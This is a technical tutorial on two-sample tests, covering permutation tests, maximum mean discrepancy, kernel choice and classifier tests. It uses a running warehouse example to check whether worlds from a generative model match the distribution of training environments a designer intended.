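# Two-sample tests between generated worlds and an intended task distribution

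## Generated worlds, intended distributions and what a two-sample test asks

A two-sample test is a statistical procedure for deciding, with a controlled rate of false alarms, whether two finite samples come from different distributions. A medical trial uses one to compare patients on a drug with patients on a placebo. In AI agent training, the test can compare a sample of training environments, or worlds, produced by a generative model with a sample that represents the worlds the designer wanted. A world consists of a layout, objects, dynamics (how things move and respond), a task and a reward. Papers on reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards, often call a world a level.

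A statistical check is needed partly because a generator produces worlds faster than people can review them. Even with unlimited time, reviewing worlds one at a time would miss some faults. If a designer wants a third of the warehouses to be at night and the generator makes nearly all of them in daylight, each warehouse is still fine on its own, but the collection has the wrong mix. In their survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) judge that checks of an environment's correctness are well established, while research on evaluating diversity, complexity and fidelity lags behind.

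A generator can be an ordinary program that places shelves and lamps by rule, or a neural network that renders a world as someone moves through it. Genie 4 is a current example of the neural kind, announced for Google DeepMind on 27 October 2026 by Hadsell, Rivas and Qi (2026) in *Genie 4*. Gangwar (2026), in *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move*, reports that users can change the weather or add people and objects while the scene runs, using prompts in ordinary language. A user can request a dark warehouse with someone crossing the aisle in about one sentence. The scene stays consistent for up to two minutes, double the limit of Genie 3, and longer sessions can still show visual inconsistencies. Trusted testers had access first, and on 18 November Rivas and Kumar (2026), in *Genie 4 is now available*, announced access for subscribers to Google's AI Ultra plan.

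SIMA 2, a Google DeepMind agent built on Gemini, learns partly in generated worlds. It receives video frames and outputs keyboard and mouse actions. According to *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025), most of its training data came from people playing commercial games and research environments, and the main round of reinforcement learning also used only those environments. The team used Genie 3 worlds for evaluation and self-improvement. In the self-improvement loop, one foundation model sets a task, the agent attempts it, and another model scores the attempt, while the world model generates the surroundings. The agent can learn from this loop without a person checking the task, the score or the scene.

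### The designer's distribution and the generator's

A designer who wants to train a robot agent might write that it should face "cluttered warehouses, about a third of them at night, sometimes with people walking through". The designer has in mind a probability distribution over worlds, because "a third" and "sometimes" are properties of a collection and no single world can satisfy them.

Reinforcement learning's standard way to write this down is a contextual Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process models one environment as a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how likely each next state is, and a reward. The contextual version adds a parameter x, the context, and a distribution p(x) over its values. Each value of x fixes one environment. For the warehouse, x would record where the shelves stand, how many pallets block the floor, how bright the lamps are, who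 walks where, and which box the robot must fetch. *DRED* (Garcin, Doran and colleagues, 2024) uses this model for game levels, and its agent receives only observations from within the level, never x itself.

The intended distribution, P, is the distribution over worlds that results from drawing x from the designer's p(x). The generator also has a distribution over worlds, Q, even if nobody has written it down. *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* (Yang, 2026) defines a world model as learned dynamics, learned rewards and a learned distribution of tasks, which makes it a "generator of curriculum" as well as a simulator of physics. Yang wants that task distribution to resemble the real world's, but a designer may want a different one. If real warehouses run at night one hour in ten, a designer may still sensibly ask for a third of the generated worlds to be at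 night when training a robot that performs poorly in the dark. P then includes night at the requested rate of one third.

Q can miss P by containing worlds that do not belong at all, such as a supermarket or a flooded loading bay. It can also contain nothing but good warehouses and get the rates wrong. Garcin and colleagues call a level in-context if its parameters belong to the target set and out-of-context otherwise, and they stress that one simulator can hold several different tasks. Their illustration is a small maze where the agent sees only the adjacent tiles and has to learn that blue tiles lead to the goal. A maze whose blue tiles led nowhere would run perfectly well in the same simulator, and it would teach the wrong lesson. (They also found that generation methods with no target distribution can shift the training levels enough to hurt the agent on new ones.)

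The generator determines how much of this anyone can inspect. Li and colleagues separate symbolic synthesis, which builds environments from code and rules, from neural synthesis, which puts the environment inside a network. A symbolic generator may store x in a configuration file, but a neural one usually has no such file. The prompt and a random seed then stand in for x, and a test has to work from the generator's output.

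In the running example, the designer has 200 reference worlds, built by hand from the floor plans of warehouses where the robot will work, and has drawn 200 more from the generator. The designer assumes that the hand-built worlds are draws from P. If the builders forgot to include people, a generator that correctly includes them will look wrong.

### Four forms that P may take

The choice of test depends mostly on what the designer actually holds. P may come in any of these forms:

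- A sampler or a density. A sampler is a program that produces worlds from P on demand, for instance a script that makes it night with probability one third and then scatters the pallets. It permits a two-sample test with as many reference worlds as the computing budget allows. A density is a formula for how probable any given world is, and it permits a goodness-of-fit test, which compares the generated worlds with the formula directly and needs no reference worlds. The catch is that a density over x helps only if someone can recover x from a generated world, which is hard when the generator puts out nothing but video.
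- A reference sample. This is the ordinary setting for a two-sample test, with 200 worlds against 200 in the example. The designer cannot easily get more reference worlds, and that sets a ceiling on what the test can detect.
- A set of prompts. The designer has, say, 500 written requests, and so knows the intended mix of requests but has no example of a world that answers any of them properly. A text and a world are different kinds of object, so no two-sample test applies to them as they stand. What the prompts do permit is a conditional check: whether each world has the attributes its own prompt calls for, and whether the failures pile up on particular prompts.
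- A prose description. The warehouse sentence permits tests of separate claims. "About a third of them at night" becomes a test of a proportion, once the designer decides how far "about" stretches. "Sometimes" rules out never and always and settles little else. Aisle width does not occur in the sentence, so no test of the sentence can cover it. The alternative is to build a reference sample from the prose and run a two-sample test on that, in which case the result is only as good as the building.

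The first two forms allow a test of the whole distribution in principle, while prompts and prose allow tests only of the properties they specify. Tests based on prompts or prose usually need a judge model, which is a language or vision-language model that labels the attributes of each world.

### Null hypothesis, errors and power

The null hypothesis of a two-sample test is that P = Q, and the alternative is any difference between them. The test reduces the two samples to one number, the test statistic, which tends to be larger when the distributions differ. It rejects the null hypothesis if the statistic exceeds a threshold.

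A crude statistic for the warehouses is the absolute difference between the two samples' shares of night worlds. If 66 of the 200 reference worlds (33%) and 44 of the 200 generated worlds (22%) are at night, the statistic is 11 percentage points. Two samples from the same distribution would also differ a little, so we can't interpret this number without knowing how large a gap chance alone produces.

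The p-value is the probability of getting a statistic at least as large as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true. For 66 against 44, it is about 0.02. This is not the probability that P and Q are equal, so a designer who had good reason to trust the generator beforehand may still trust it somewhat after this result.

The designer picks a significance level, commonly 5%, before looking at the data and rejects when the p-value is at or below it. The level caps the rate of false alarms, which are rejections when P and Q are the same. At a 5% level, a designer with a perfect generator who runs a fresh test every day for a hundred days should expect up to five false alarms. The opposite error is failing to reject when P and Q differ, and power is the probability of avoiding it. The designer can't simply set power like the false-alarm rate, because it depends on the size of the difference,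 the number of worlds, and whether the statistic responds to that kind of difference.

A rough calculation illustrates the sizes involved, using a normal approximation with 200 worlds on each side and a 5% significance level. In every case, a third of P's worlds are set at night.

| Night share in Q | Chance that the test rejects |
|---|---|
| One third (no difference) | at most about 5% |
| 30% | about 10% |
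| 25% | about 45% |
| 20% | about 85% |
| 10% | over 99% |

A test with 200 worlds on each side will detect a generator that produces far too few night worlds, but will usually miss one whose night share is three points too low. Detecting that three-point gap with 80% power would take around 3,000 worlds on each side. If the reference sample stays at 200, even an unlimited supply of generated worlds leaves the power below 20%, because P's night share is still uncertain. Tightening the significance level also reduces power. At 1% instead of 5%, the chance of catching a generator with 20% night worlds falls from about 85% to about 65%.

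The table is also the reason why a test that fails to reject has not shown a match, which takes a differently built test.

### Why shuffling the labels gives a valid threshold

For a difference of two proportions, textbooks supply the distribution of the statistic under the null hypothesis. For most statistics that one would want to compute on whole worlds they supply nothing usable. The permutation test gets the threshold from the data instead:

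1. Compute the statistic on the real samples.
2. Pool all 400 worlds, forget which were reference and which were generated, and deal them at random into two groups of 200.
3. Compute the same statistic on the two groups.
4. Repeat the dealing many times, say B = 999.
5. Count the shuffles whose statistic is at least as large as the real one. If there are k of them, the p-value is (1 + k) / (B + 1).

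With 110 night worlds in the pool, a shuffle puts 55 in each group on average, and the gap between the groups has a standard deviation of about 4.5 percentage points. Around 18 shuffles in 999 produce a gap at least as large as the 11 points between the real samples, which gives the p-value of about 0.02.

Suppose the null hypothesis is true and all 400 worlds are independent draws from one distribution. Then the worlds are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them does not change the probability of the list. The labels "reference" and "generated" are therefore arbitrary, and the real split is equivalent to a random choice from roughly 10^119 possible splits. This makes the real statistic equally likely to land at any rank when it is pooled with the 999 shuffled ones. Its chance of being in the top 50 is 5%, or a little less if ties occur, so rejecting exactly when it lands there gives a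 false-alarm rate of at most 5%. The 1 in the formula counts the real split as one of the thousand. Without it, the p-value could be zero and the guarantee would fail slightly.

This argument holds for any statistic, any sample size and worlds of any complexity, but it requires exchangeability, which generated worlds can break in ways that are easy to overlook. Suppose the 200 generated warehouses are 20 base scenes with ten small variations each, and every variation keeps the lighting of its base scene. When counting nights, the designer effectively has only 20 worlds. Shuffling scatters the variations of each scene across both groups, so the statistic varies much less across shuffles than it would across real samples, and the threshold comes out far too low. By the same rough arithmetic as above, a generator with exactly the right night share would then set off a false alarm about 40% of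 the time. Keeping one world per base scene fixes this but makes the sample smaller.

Reusing training worlds as reference worlds causes the opposite problem. Garcin and colleagues train their generative model on a starting set of levels from the target distribution, which is a reasonable way to keep Q near P. But if those levels also served as the reference sample, a generator that had only memorised them could look like an excellent match. The reference worlds must therefore be ones the generator never trained on. The test is also affected by selection, because if someone keeps the 200 best-looking worlds out of 1,000, it concerns the distribution after that selection. The result then applies to training only if the agent's worlds are selected the same way.

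Even when these conditions hold, shuffling controls only false alarms, and the test's power depends on the statistic. The night-share statistic can have little power against differences that matter. A generator could make a third of its warehouses dark and put people in as many worlds as the designer wanted, but never put a person in a dark warehouse. If the reference worlds do have people at night, P and Q differ in the case where the robot is most likely to hit someone, and neither the share of night worlds nor the share of worlds with people would reveal the difference.

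## Maximum mean discrepancy

A designer who suspects that the generator keeps people out of dark warehouses can compare the share of worlds that are dark and contain a person in the generated set and the intended distribution, but nobody can list every such combination in advance. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) instead compares the averages of a very large family of functions at once and keeps the largest difference. *A Kernel Two-Sample Test* (Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2012) gives the standard account.

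### The largest difference in means

Write x for a reference world and y for a generated one, after a feature map has turned each into numbers. A function f gives every world a score, for instance 1 if it is dark and 0 if it isn't. The difference between the mean of f over P and its mean over Q is then the difference in night shares. MMD is the largest such difference over a class of functions F:

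MMD(P, Q) = max over f in F of [ E f(x) − E f(y) ]

The functions in F must be limited in size, because multiplying f by ten makes the difference ten times as large. They must also be limited in how sharply they vary, because if two finite samples have no world in common, some function equals 1 on every reference world and 0 on every generated one, even when P = Q. Gretton and colleagues want a class rich enough that MMD is zero only when P = Q, but restrictive enough that an estimate from samples converges quickly as the samples grow.

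Their choice starts from a kernel, k(a, b), which scores how similar two worlds are. The Gaussian kernel exp(−(a − b)²/2) gives identical worlds a 1 and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Behind every valid kernel there is a map φ that sends each world to a point in some space, often one with infinitely many dimensions, so that k(a, b) is the inner product of φ(a) and φ(b). The functions in this space (a reproducing kernel Hilbert space) are vectors too, and f(a) is the inner product of f with φ(a). F is the unit ball, meaning all functions whose length in this space is at most 1. The rest follows in four steps:

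1. The mean of f over P is the inner product of f with μ_P, the average of φ(x) over P. This average is the mean embedding of P, and Q has one as well, μ_Q.
2. The difference in means is therefore the inner product of f with μ_P − μ_Q.
3. Among vectors of length at most 1, the one that points along μ_P − μ_Q makes this inner product largest, and the result is the length of μ_P − μ_Q. So MMD is the distance between the two mean embeddings.
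4. Squaring that distance and multiplying out leaves only inner products of averages, which are averages of kernel values:

MMD² = E k(x, x′) + E k(y, y′) − 2 E k(x, y)

Here x and x′ are independent draws from P, and y and y′ are independent draws from Q. MMD² is the average similarity within P, plus the average similarity within Q, minus twice the average similarity between P and Q. If P = Q, all three averages are equal, so the terms cancel. This formula avoids having to search through the functions or compute φ.

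To estimate MMD² from m reference worlds and n generated ones, replace each expectation by an average over pairs:

estimate = (sum of k(xᵢ, xⱼ) over i ≠ j) / (m(m − 1)) + (sum of k(yᵢ, yⱼ) over i ≠ j) / (n(n − 1)) − 2 (sum of all k(xᵢ, yⱼ)) / (mn)

Leaving out the pairs that match a world with itself makes the estimate unbiased, so it is right on average over repeated samples. It can be negative, which is normal when the distributions are close.

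### Six warehouses

Suppose the designer gives each warehouse a clutter score. Three reference worlds score 1, 2 and 3, and three generated worlds score 4, 5 and 6. With the kernel exp(−(x − y)²/2), scores one apart have similarity 0.607, scores two apart 0.135, and scores three apart 0.011.

| Pairs | Distances | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Within the reference sample | 1, 1, 2 | 0.449 |
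| Within the generated sample | 1, 1, 2 | 0.449 |
| Between the samples | 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5 | 0.101 |

The estimate of MMD² is 0.449 + 0.449 − 2 × 0.101, or about 0.70.

Six worlds can be split into two labelled groups of three in 20 ways, few enough to try them all instead of shuffling at random. Only the real split and the same split with its labels swapped reach the observed value of 0.70. The next highest value is 0.28, from splits such as {1, 2, 6} against {3, 4, 5}. The p-value is 2/20 = 0.10, so the test does not reject at the 5% level, although every generated warehouse is more cluttered than every reference warehouse. Swapping the labels never changes MMD, so with three worlds a side the p-value cannot fall below 0.10, whatever the data. With four a side there are 70 splits and the minimum is 2/70, about 0.03.

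Some software includes self-pairs, which raises the estimate here from 0.70 to 1.06. The p-value stays the same because, with equal sample sizes and a Gaussian kernel, both versions rank the splits identically. But a reader can learn very little from an MMD value without knowing the kernel and the estimator.

### The witness function

The function that achieves the largest difference is the witness function. By the third step above it points along μ_P − μ_Q, so apart from a scaling factor its value at any world t is

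w(t) = E k(x, t) − E k(y, t)

The value w(t) is the average similarity of t to the reference worlds minus its average similarity to the generated ones. In the example, w is about 0.69 at a clutter score of 2, crosses zero at 3.5 and is about −0.69 at 5. It is close to zero at 10, where neither sample has any worlds. The designer can sort the worlds by w and look at both ends of the list to see which kinds the generator makes too rarely (highest w) and too often (lowest w).

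Kübler, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2021), in *A Witness Two-Sample Test*, build on the fact that the MMD statistic is the difference between the witness's means on the two samples. Their test learns a witness from one part of the data and compares its means on the rest. *Localizing Global Discrepancies* (2026) derives that if a fraction ε of the generated worlds comes from a foreign distribution and the rest follow the intended one, MMD² shrinks in proportion to ε², but the witness only in proportion to ε. Cutting the foreign worlds from 10% to 1% therefore divides MMD² by 100 and the witness by 10. An estimated witness has peaks and troughs even when P = Q, so it is worth interpreting only after the test has rejected P = Q.

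### What a kernel can and can't detect

A kernel is characteristic if different distributions always have different mean embeddings, so that MMD is zero only when P = Q. Gaussian and Laplace kernels are characteristic. The linear kernel, which is the inner product of two feature vectors, compares only means. A polynomial kernel of degree two compares means and variances, but Gretton and colleagues note that it cannot distinguish two distributions that differ only in how heavy their tails are. If the feature map leaves people out of the description of a world, no kernel can recover that information.

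The generator that never places people in night worlds is a good test case. Suppose people appear in 30% of worlds under both P and Q, and that under P they are as common at night as by day.

| World | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Night, with a person | 10% | 0% |
| Night, nobody | 23.3% | 33.3% |
| Day, with a person | 20% | 30% |
| Day, nobody | 46.7% | 36.7% |

Suppose each world is described by two binary numbers, one for whether it is night and one for whether a person is present. With the linear kernel, MMD is exactly zero, because the generated worlds and the intended distribution have the same share of night worlds and the same share of worlds with a person. With the Gaussian kernel, MMD² is about 0.006, so the test can detect the fault in principle. But by a rough calculation, a test at the 5% level with 200 worlds per side has only about a 40% chance of detecting it. The kernel still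 scores a dark warehouse with a person as fairly similar to one without, so chance differences in the two overall shares hide much of the signal.

A stricter kernel scores 1 for two worlds in the same row of the table and 0 otherwise. MMD² is then the sum of the squared differences between the two columns, a special case that Gretton and colleagues work out for finite sets. Here it equals 0.04, and the power rises to about 95% by the same rough arithmetic. Both kernels are characteristic on these four kinds of world, but this guarantees only that the test will find the difference given enough data.

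A test may need a very large sample to detect a difference. Gretton and colleagues prove that no test has guaranteed power at a fixed sample size, and their construction resembles a generator that memorises. Suppose a generator stores 40,000 true draws from P and replays them at random with replacement. About 61% of samples of 200 contain no repeated world, and such a sample is indistinguishable from 200 fresh draws from P.

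Kernels can compare data that aren't vectors. Gretton and colleagues ran the test on graphs, so a designer could compare floor plans as networks of aisles and junctions. The test can handle traffic scenes and video clips too, given a suitable feature map. A kernel can also include the prompt, so that it mainly compares worlds made from similar requests.

### Choosing the bandwidth

The Gaussian kernel exp(−‖x − y‖²/(2σ²)) has an adjustable width σ, called the bandwidth. For any two distinct worlds, the kernel value approaches 0 as σ goes to zero and 1 as σ grows without limit, and MMD vanishes at both extremes. The usual compromise is the median rule, which sets σ to the median distance between worlds in the pooled sample. This does not raise the false-alarm rate of a permutation test, because permuting the labels leaves the pooled sample and its median unchanged.

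Setting the kernel's bandwidth to the median distance can greatly reduce the test's power. In the night-and-people example the median distance is 1, which gives the Gaussian kernel with 40% power. Chatterjee and Bhattacharya (2023), in *Boosting the Power of Kernel Two-Sample Tests*, explain that the rule does poorly when the distributions differ on a scale far from the median distance. If floor area varies by thousands of square metres and the generator places pallets 20 centimetres too close together, the median distance mostly reflects floor area and is far too large a scale for the pallet error. Rescaling the features helps in that case, but not when the right scale changes from one region to another.

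One remedy is to use several bandwidths. Running five tests at the 5% level and rejecting if any one rejects could produce a false alarm up to 25% of the time, so the combined test needs a correction. Schrab and colleagues, in an adaptive test published in 2023, calculate the correction from the shuffles. They run each shuffle through all the bandwidths to estimate how often at least one would reject by chance. Because nearby bandwidths give nearly the same answer, this correction loses less power than testing each bandwidth at 1%. Chatterjee and Bhattacharya instead combine the MMD² estimates into one statistic that accounts for the correlations between them. On noisy images of handwritten digits, their test could still distinguish different digits at noise levels where single-kernel tests could not. Neither method holds back any data, which matters with 200 reference worlds.

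### Learned kernels

The other remedy is to learn the kernel. In *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2020) point out that a Gaussian kernel measures similarity the same way everywhere, so the same width must work in every region. Their kernel passes each world through a neural network and applies a Gaussian kernel to the output. They multiply this by a Gaussian kernel on the raw input and keep a small part of the product independent of the network, so that the full kernel remains characteristic even if training goes wrong.

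Liu and colleagues train the network to maximise MMD² divided by its standard deviation when P and Q differ, because this ratio determines the test's power for large samples. Maximising MMD alone would be a mistake, since multiplying a kernel by ten multiplies MMD² by ten without improving the test. They train on one part of the data and run the permutation test on the other. If they had used the same worlds for both, the kernel would have fit chance features of the sample, and a valid test would have had to retrain the network for every shuffle.

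The gain depends on the data. In a comparison of 200 real handwritten digits with 200 from a generative network, the learned kernel detected the difference 56% of the time and a Gaussian kernel with an optimised bandwidth 19% of the time. With 400 a side the figures were nearly 100% and 36%. On particle-physics data with only four features, the two were almost level: 40% against 38% with 3,000 samples. (A two-sample test based on a classifier's accuracy turns out to be nearly a special case of MMD, with a kernel that registers only which side of the decision boundary each item falls on.)

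They also tested CIFAR-10.1, a set of images that other researchers had collected to imitate the test set of CIFAR-10, a standard image benchmark. After training on 1,000 images from each set and testing on 1,031, the learned kernel rejected the hypothesis that the two sets share a distribution in 74% of runs, against 32% for the optimised Gaussian. This is their most sobering result for anyone who builds reference worlds by hand, because the people who collected CIFAR-10.1 were trying to sample from the same distribution and still produced a different one.

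The 200 digits in that comparison were all test images, and the network had trained on others. A designer who splits 200 reference worlds in half has only 100 to learn from and 100 to test on. With so few, I would expect several fixed bandwidths to be the safer choice. A network trained beforehand on other warehouses avoids the split, but the test then depends on whether the network's features respond to the generator's particular faults.

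### More features, less power

Describing each world by more numbers can make MMD less likely to detect a difference between P and Q. Gretton and colleagues report a simulation in which MMD's performance improved as dimensions were added, but *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* (Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues, 2014; published in 2015 with Ramdas as first author) traces such results to the way the simulations were set up. If every added coordinate also differs between P and Q, the problem gets easier as dimensions are added. For a fair comparison, the paper holds fixed the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much information separates two distributions. The divergence stays fixed if P and Q differ by a shift in one coordinate and all the added coordinates are identical under both.

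Under that condition power fell with dimension in all their simulations. For two Gaussian distributions in d dimensions, with standard deviation s and means a distance δ apart, the median rule gives

MMD² ≈ δ² / (e s² (d + 2))

Going from 10 features to 1,000 makes MMD² about 84 times smaller, even though the shift is the same size. The chance variation in the estimate shrinks more slowly, so the shift becomes harder to detect. The median rule gives about the best bandwidth for this pair, and much smaller bandwidths make MMD² shrink exponentially with the number of features. Laplace distributions have a sharper peak and heavier tails. For them, with a Laplace kernel, the median rule causes the exponential decline, and a much wider kernel does better.

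The error in estimating MMD has a bound that doesn't depend on dimension, which caused part of the confusion about how well MMD tests work in high dimensions. The bound makes MMD easy to estimate there, but telling a tiny MMD from zero is harder. A designer who feeds in all the pixels of a rendered warehouse in case the robot needs them is likely to end up with a test that rarely rejects.

### Cost

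Computing MMD requires the similarity of every pair of worlds. With 200 worlds in each sample, that is 79,800 pairs, and each shuffle re-sums the same similarities without recomputing them. With 3,000 in each sample, there are about 18 million pairs, which still take little computation compared with rendering the 6,000 worlds. The quadratic growth becomes a problem when a generator runs continuously, since 100,000 worlds in each sample give 20 billion pairs.

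The oldest shortcut, also from Gretton and colleagues, uses each world in only one comparison. Its running time grows linearly with the number of worlds, but the estimate is so noisy that the test loses power. An intermediate version computes MMD within blocks of worlds and averages the results. Song and Chen (2021), in *A Fast and Effective Large-Scale Two-Sample Test Based on Kernels*, found that the block version has little power to detect differences in spread, and designed a block test with a separate statistic for them. With 10,000 samples a side, their test took 0.27 seconds and the older block test took 4.4. Two tests whose running time is linear in theory took 20 and 55 seconds because both had to tune their parameters first.

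Chatalic, Letizia and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Nyström-Based Kernel Two-Sample Test with Permutations*, choose a limited number of landmark worlds from the pooled sample and describe every other world by its similarity to them. The test statistic is the distance between the two samples' average descriptions. With 500 landmarks, comparing 200,000 worlds takes 100 million similarity computations instead of 20 billion. Drawing the landmarks from the pool without regard to the labels preserves the permutation test's control of false alarms. Chatalic et al. prove that, under conditions on the kernel and the data, the smallest MMD their test can reliably detect shrinks with sample size as fast as any test could achieve, and that the test takes less than quadratic time, whereas the block tests need quadratic time to match that rate.

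*A Martingale Kernel Two-Sample Test* (Chatterjee and Ramdas, 2025) removes the shuffles instead. It still compares all pairs, so its running time remains quadratic. The test goes through the worlds in order, taking one reference and one generated world at a time. At each step it estimates the witness function from the earlier worlds only and records the difference between the function's values at the two new worlds. If P = Q, each difference is zero on average, whatever came before. Their suitably scaled average then approaches a standard normal distribution, so a 5% test rejects when it exceeds 1.645. The paper reports a minor loss of power. The false-alarm rate is also only approximately right, whereas shuffling is exact and takes little compute at 200 worlds a side, so there is little reason to give it up at that size.

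Gretton and colleagues also give thresholds that hold for any distributions without shuffling or large samples, but these are very conservative. In the night-and-people example with 200 worlds in each sample, one of them is about 0.12 for MMD² (self-pairs included), while shuffling would give a threshold near 0.009.

### Ratios instead of differences

MMD's witness is a smoothed difference between two densities, so it has trouble with rare worlds. If worlds with blocked fire exits make up 0.1% of P and 2% of Q, the generator makes them twenty times too often, but the difference is under two percentage points. Ribero, Schrab and Gretton (2026), in *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests*, build tests from f-divergences, a family of distances that each average a convex function f of the density ratio over Q. Their method estimates the ratio with a kernel on one part of the data, using a regularisation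 penalty to keep the estimate stable. It then computes the divergence on the other part and sets the threshold by shuffling.

The hockey-stick divergence is the easiest to interpret. For worlds that are at least γ times as common under P as under Q, it is their total probability under P minus γ times their total probability under Q. With γ = 2 in the night-and-people table, only dark warehouses with a person qualify, and the divergence is 0.10. Swapping P and Q picks out the worlds that the generator makes too often instead. The two directions give different answers, so the paper suggests taking their average or maximum.

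No single divergence performed best across their experiments, but in most settings at least one did well. They therefore combine several into one test, f-Agg, using the method of Schrab and colleagues. The combined test suits a designer who doesn't know what sort of fault to expect, but it requires splitting the sample again. Their power guarantees for smooth choices of f assume that the ratio stays within fixed limits. A generator that never makes some kind of intended world breaks that assumption, because the ratio is infinite for those worlds. The test still controls false alarms, because that control comes from the shuffling.

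### When the designer can write down a density

A designer who can write P as a density over the warehouse parameters can run a goodness-of-fit test without reference worlds, such as one based on the kernel Stein discrepancy. *Minimax Lower Bounds of Kernel Discrepancy Estimation* (Cribeiro-Ramallo, Kalinke and Szabó, 2026) describes this discrepancy as an MMD with a kernel chosen so that the mean embedding of P is zero. Two of the three averages in MMD² involve P, so they become zero, leaving only the average similarity within the generated sample under the new kernel.

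A recipe called a Stein operator builds this kernel from an ordinary one and the slope of the logarithm of P's density. Suppose the designer wants clutter scores to follow a normal distribution with mean 2 and standard deviation 1. Write u and v for two scores minus 2. Starting from the Gaussian kernel of the six-warehouse example, the recipe gives

exp(−(u − v)²/2) × (uv + 1 − 2(u − v)²)

This averages 3.28 over the three pairs of generated scores 4, 5 and 6, and would average −0.77 for scores of 1, 2 and 3. There are no labels to shuffle, so the threshold has to come from simulating many samples of the same size from P, or from a bootstrap (resampling) method if P is hard to simulate. The test uses only the slope of the log density, so it doesn't need the density's normalising constant, which is often the hardest part to compute.

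Using the slope of the log density also means that the method can miss errors in the proportions of well-separated clusters. Suppose lamp brightness forms two such clusters, night and day, and one third of the intended worlds are set at night. Within the night cluster, the density is one third times the density of night-time brightness. Taking the slope of the logarithm removes this constant factor, whatever its value. A generator with realistic nights and realistic days can therefore pass even if their proportion is far off, so the night share needs its own test of a proportion.

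## Classifier two-sample tests

A classifier two-sample test (C2ST) trains a classifier on labelled examples to distinguish reference worlds from generated ones, whereas a kernel fixes in advance which worlds count as similar. If P = Q, no classifier can beat guessing on worlds it has not seen, so an accuracy reliably above 50% on such worlds is evidence of a difference. Researchers studying dataset shift use the same method and call it a domain classifier. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) traces the idea to a 2003 paper by Friedman and sets out the version that most later work starts from.

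### The five steps

1. Label every reference world 0 and every generated world 1.
2. Shuffle the pooled worlds and split them into a training set and a held-out set.
3. Train a classifier on the training set.
4. Compute its accuracy on the held-out set.
5. Compare the number of correct answers with the binomial distribution that guessing would produce.

The designer with 200 reference and 200 generated warehouses might train on 100 of each and hold out the other 200. Suppose the classifier labels 116 of the 200 held-out worlds correctly, or 58%. Under the null hypothesis, each answer has a ½ chance of being correct, so the number of correct answers has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of √(200 × ½ × ½), about 7.07. The result is 16/7.07 = 2.26 standard deviations above the mean, which gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.012 (0.014 by the exact binomial calculation). The test is one-sided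 because only accuracy above 50% counts as evidence against the null hypothesis. At the 5% level, 113 correct answers would have been enough to reject it.

The coin-toss argument holds only if the held-out set contains equal numbers of reference and generated worlds. With 100 reference worlds and 1,000 generated ones, a classifier that always predicts "generated" is right 91% of the time. Variations of the same base scene, which already cause false alarms in a permutation test, are a bigger problem here. If some land in the training set and others in the held-out set, the classifier can memorise the scene in training and recognise it in the held-out set. Keeping only one world per base scene again solves the problem.

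### Power and the split

Let n be the number of held-out worlds and ε the amount by which the classifier's true accuracy exceeds one half. At the 5% level, the test rejects when the observed accuracy is above 1/2 + 1.645/(2√n). The observed accuracy is roughly normal, with mean 1/2 + ε and variance (1/4 − ε²)/n. Lopez-Paz and Oquab's power formula follows:

power ≈ Φ( (ε√n − 1.645/2) / √(1/4 − ε²) )

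Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. With ε = 0.08 and n = 200, the fraction is (1.131 − 0.822)/0.494 = 0.63, and the power is about 0.73. So if the classifier's true accuracy is 58%, the test misses the difference about one time in four.

| True accuracy | Power with 200 held-out worlds | Held-out worlds needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 9% | about 15,500 |
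| 55% | 41% | about 620 |
| 58% | 73% | about 240 |
| 60% | 89% | about 150 |
| 70% | over 99% | about 40 |

More training worlds usually make the classifier more accurate, but they leave fewer worlds to test it on. If the designer trains on 300 of the 400 worlds and holds out 100, the classifier must reach about 61% accuracy for the test to have the same power as it would with 58% accuracy on 200 held-out worlds. If the designer trains on 100 and holds out 300, 56.5% is enough. Lopez-Paz and Oquab connect this trade-off to the choice of classifier, since a simple one needs little training data but misses complicated patterns, while a flexible one can detect them but needs more data. The designer may try as many classifiers as they like, as long as they use only the training set to do so.

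The choice of classifier can determine whether the test detects a fault, as with the generator that never puts people in dark warehouses. The best accuracy that any classifier can reach is 1/2 + TV/2, where TV is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions. In the night-and-people table TV is 0.2, so the best possible accuracy is 60%. A classifier reaches it by answering "generated" for dark empty warehouses and for bright ones with a person, and "reference" for the rest. A logistic regression on the two yes-or-no features has no difference to learn, because each feature has the same average in both distributions. The linear kernel gave an MMD of zero for the same reason. A small decision tree trained on 100 worlds of each kind will usually find the right rule. By a rough calculation, the whole procedure then detects the fault about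 80% of the time. On the same 400 worlds, the Gaussian kernel detected it about 40% of the time, and the kernel that matched worlds exactly about 95%. The exact-match kernel used every world for testing, but it was also tailored to the problem.

Cross-validation avoids setting half the worlds aside. *A Practical Guide to Sample-based Statistical Distances for Evaluating Generative Models* (Bischoff, Darcher and colleagues, 2024) uses five folds, training five classifiers on four fifths of the data each and testing each on the remaining fifth, so that every world is held out once. But the classifiers share most of their training data, so their predictions are not independent and the binomial distribution is no longer exact. Shuffling the labels and repeating the whole procedure, including training, gives a valid threshold. This is practical for a small classifier on 400 worlds.

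### The original comparison with MMD

Lopez-Paz and Oquab tested a neural network with one hidden layer of 20 units on papers from the NIPS machine-learning conference. The network had to distinguish papers from two categories, such as Bayesian inference and deep learning, at a 1% significance level across 500 trials. The held-out sets contained 138 to 394 papers.

| Comparison | C2ST | MMD, all pairs | MMD, linear time |
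|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian vs Bayesian (false alarms) | 0.2% | 2.2% | 0.8% |
| Bayesian vs deep learning | 100% | 90.6% | 26.2% |
| Bayesian vs learning theory | 100% | 100% | 23.8% |
| Bayesian vs neuroscience | 100% | 95.2% | 97.2% |
| Learning theory vs deep learning | 100% | 87.6% | 50.0% |
| Learning theory vs neuroscience | 100% | 100% | 53.8% |

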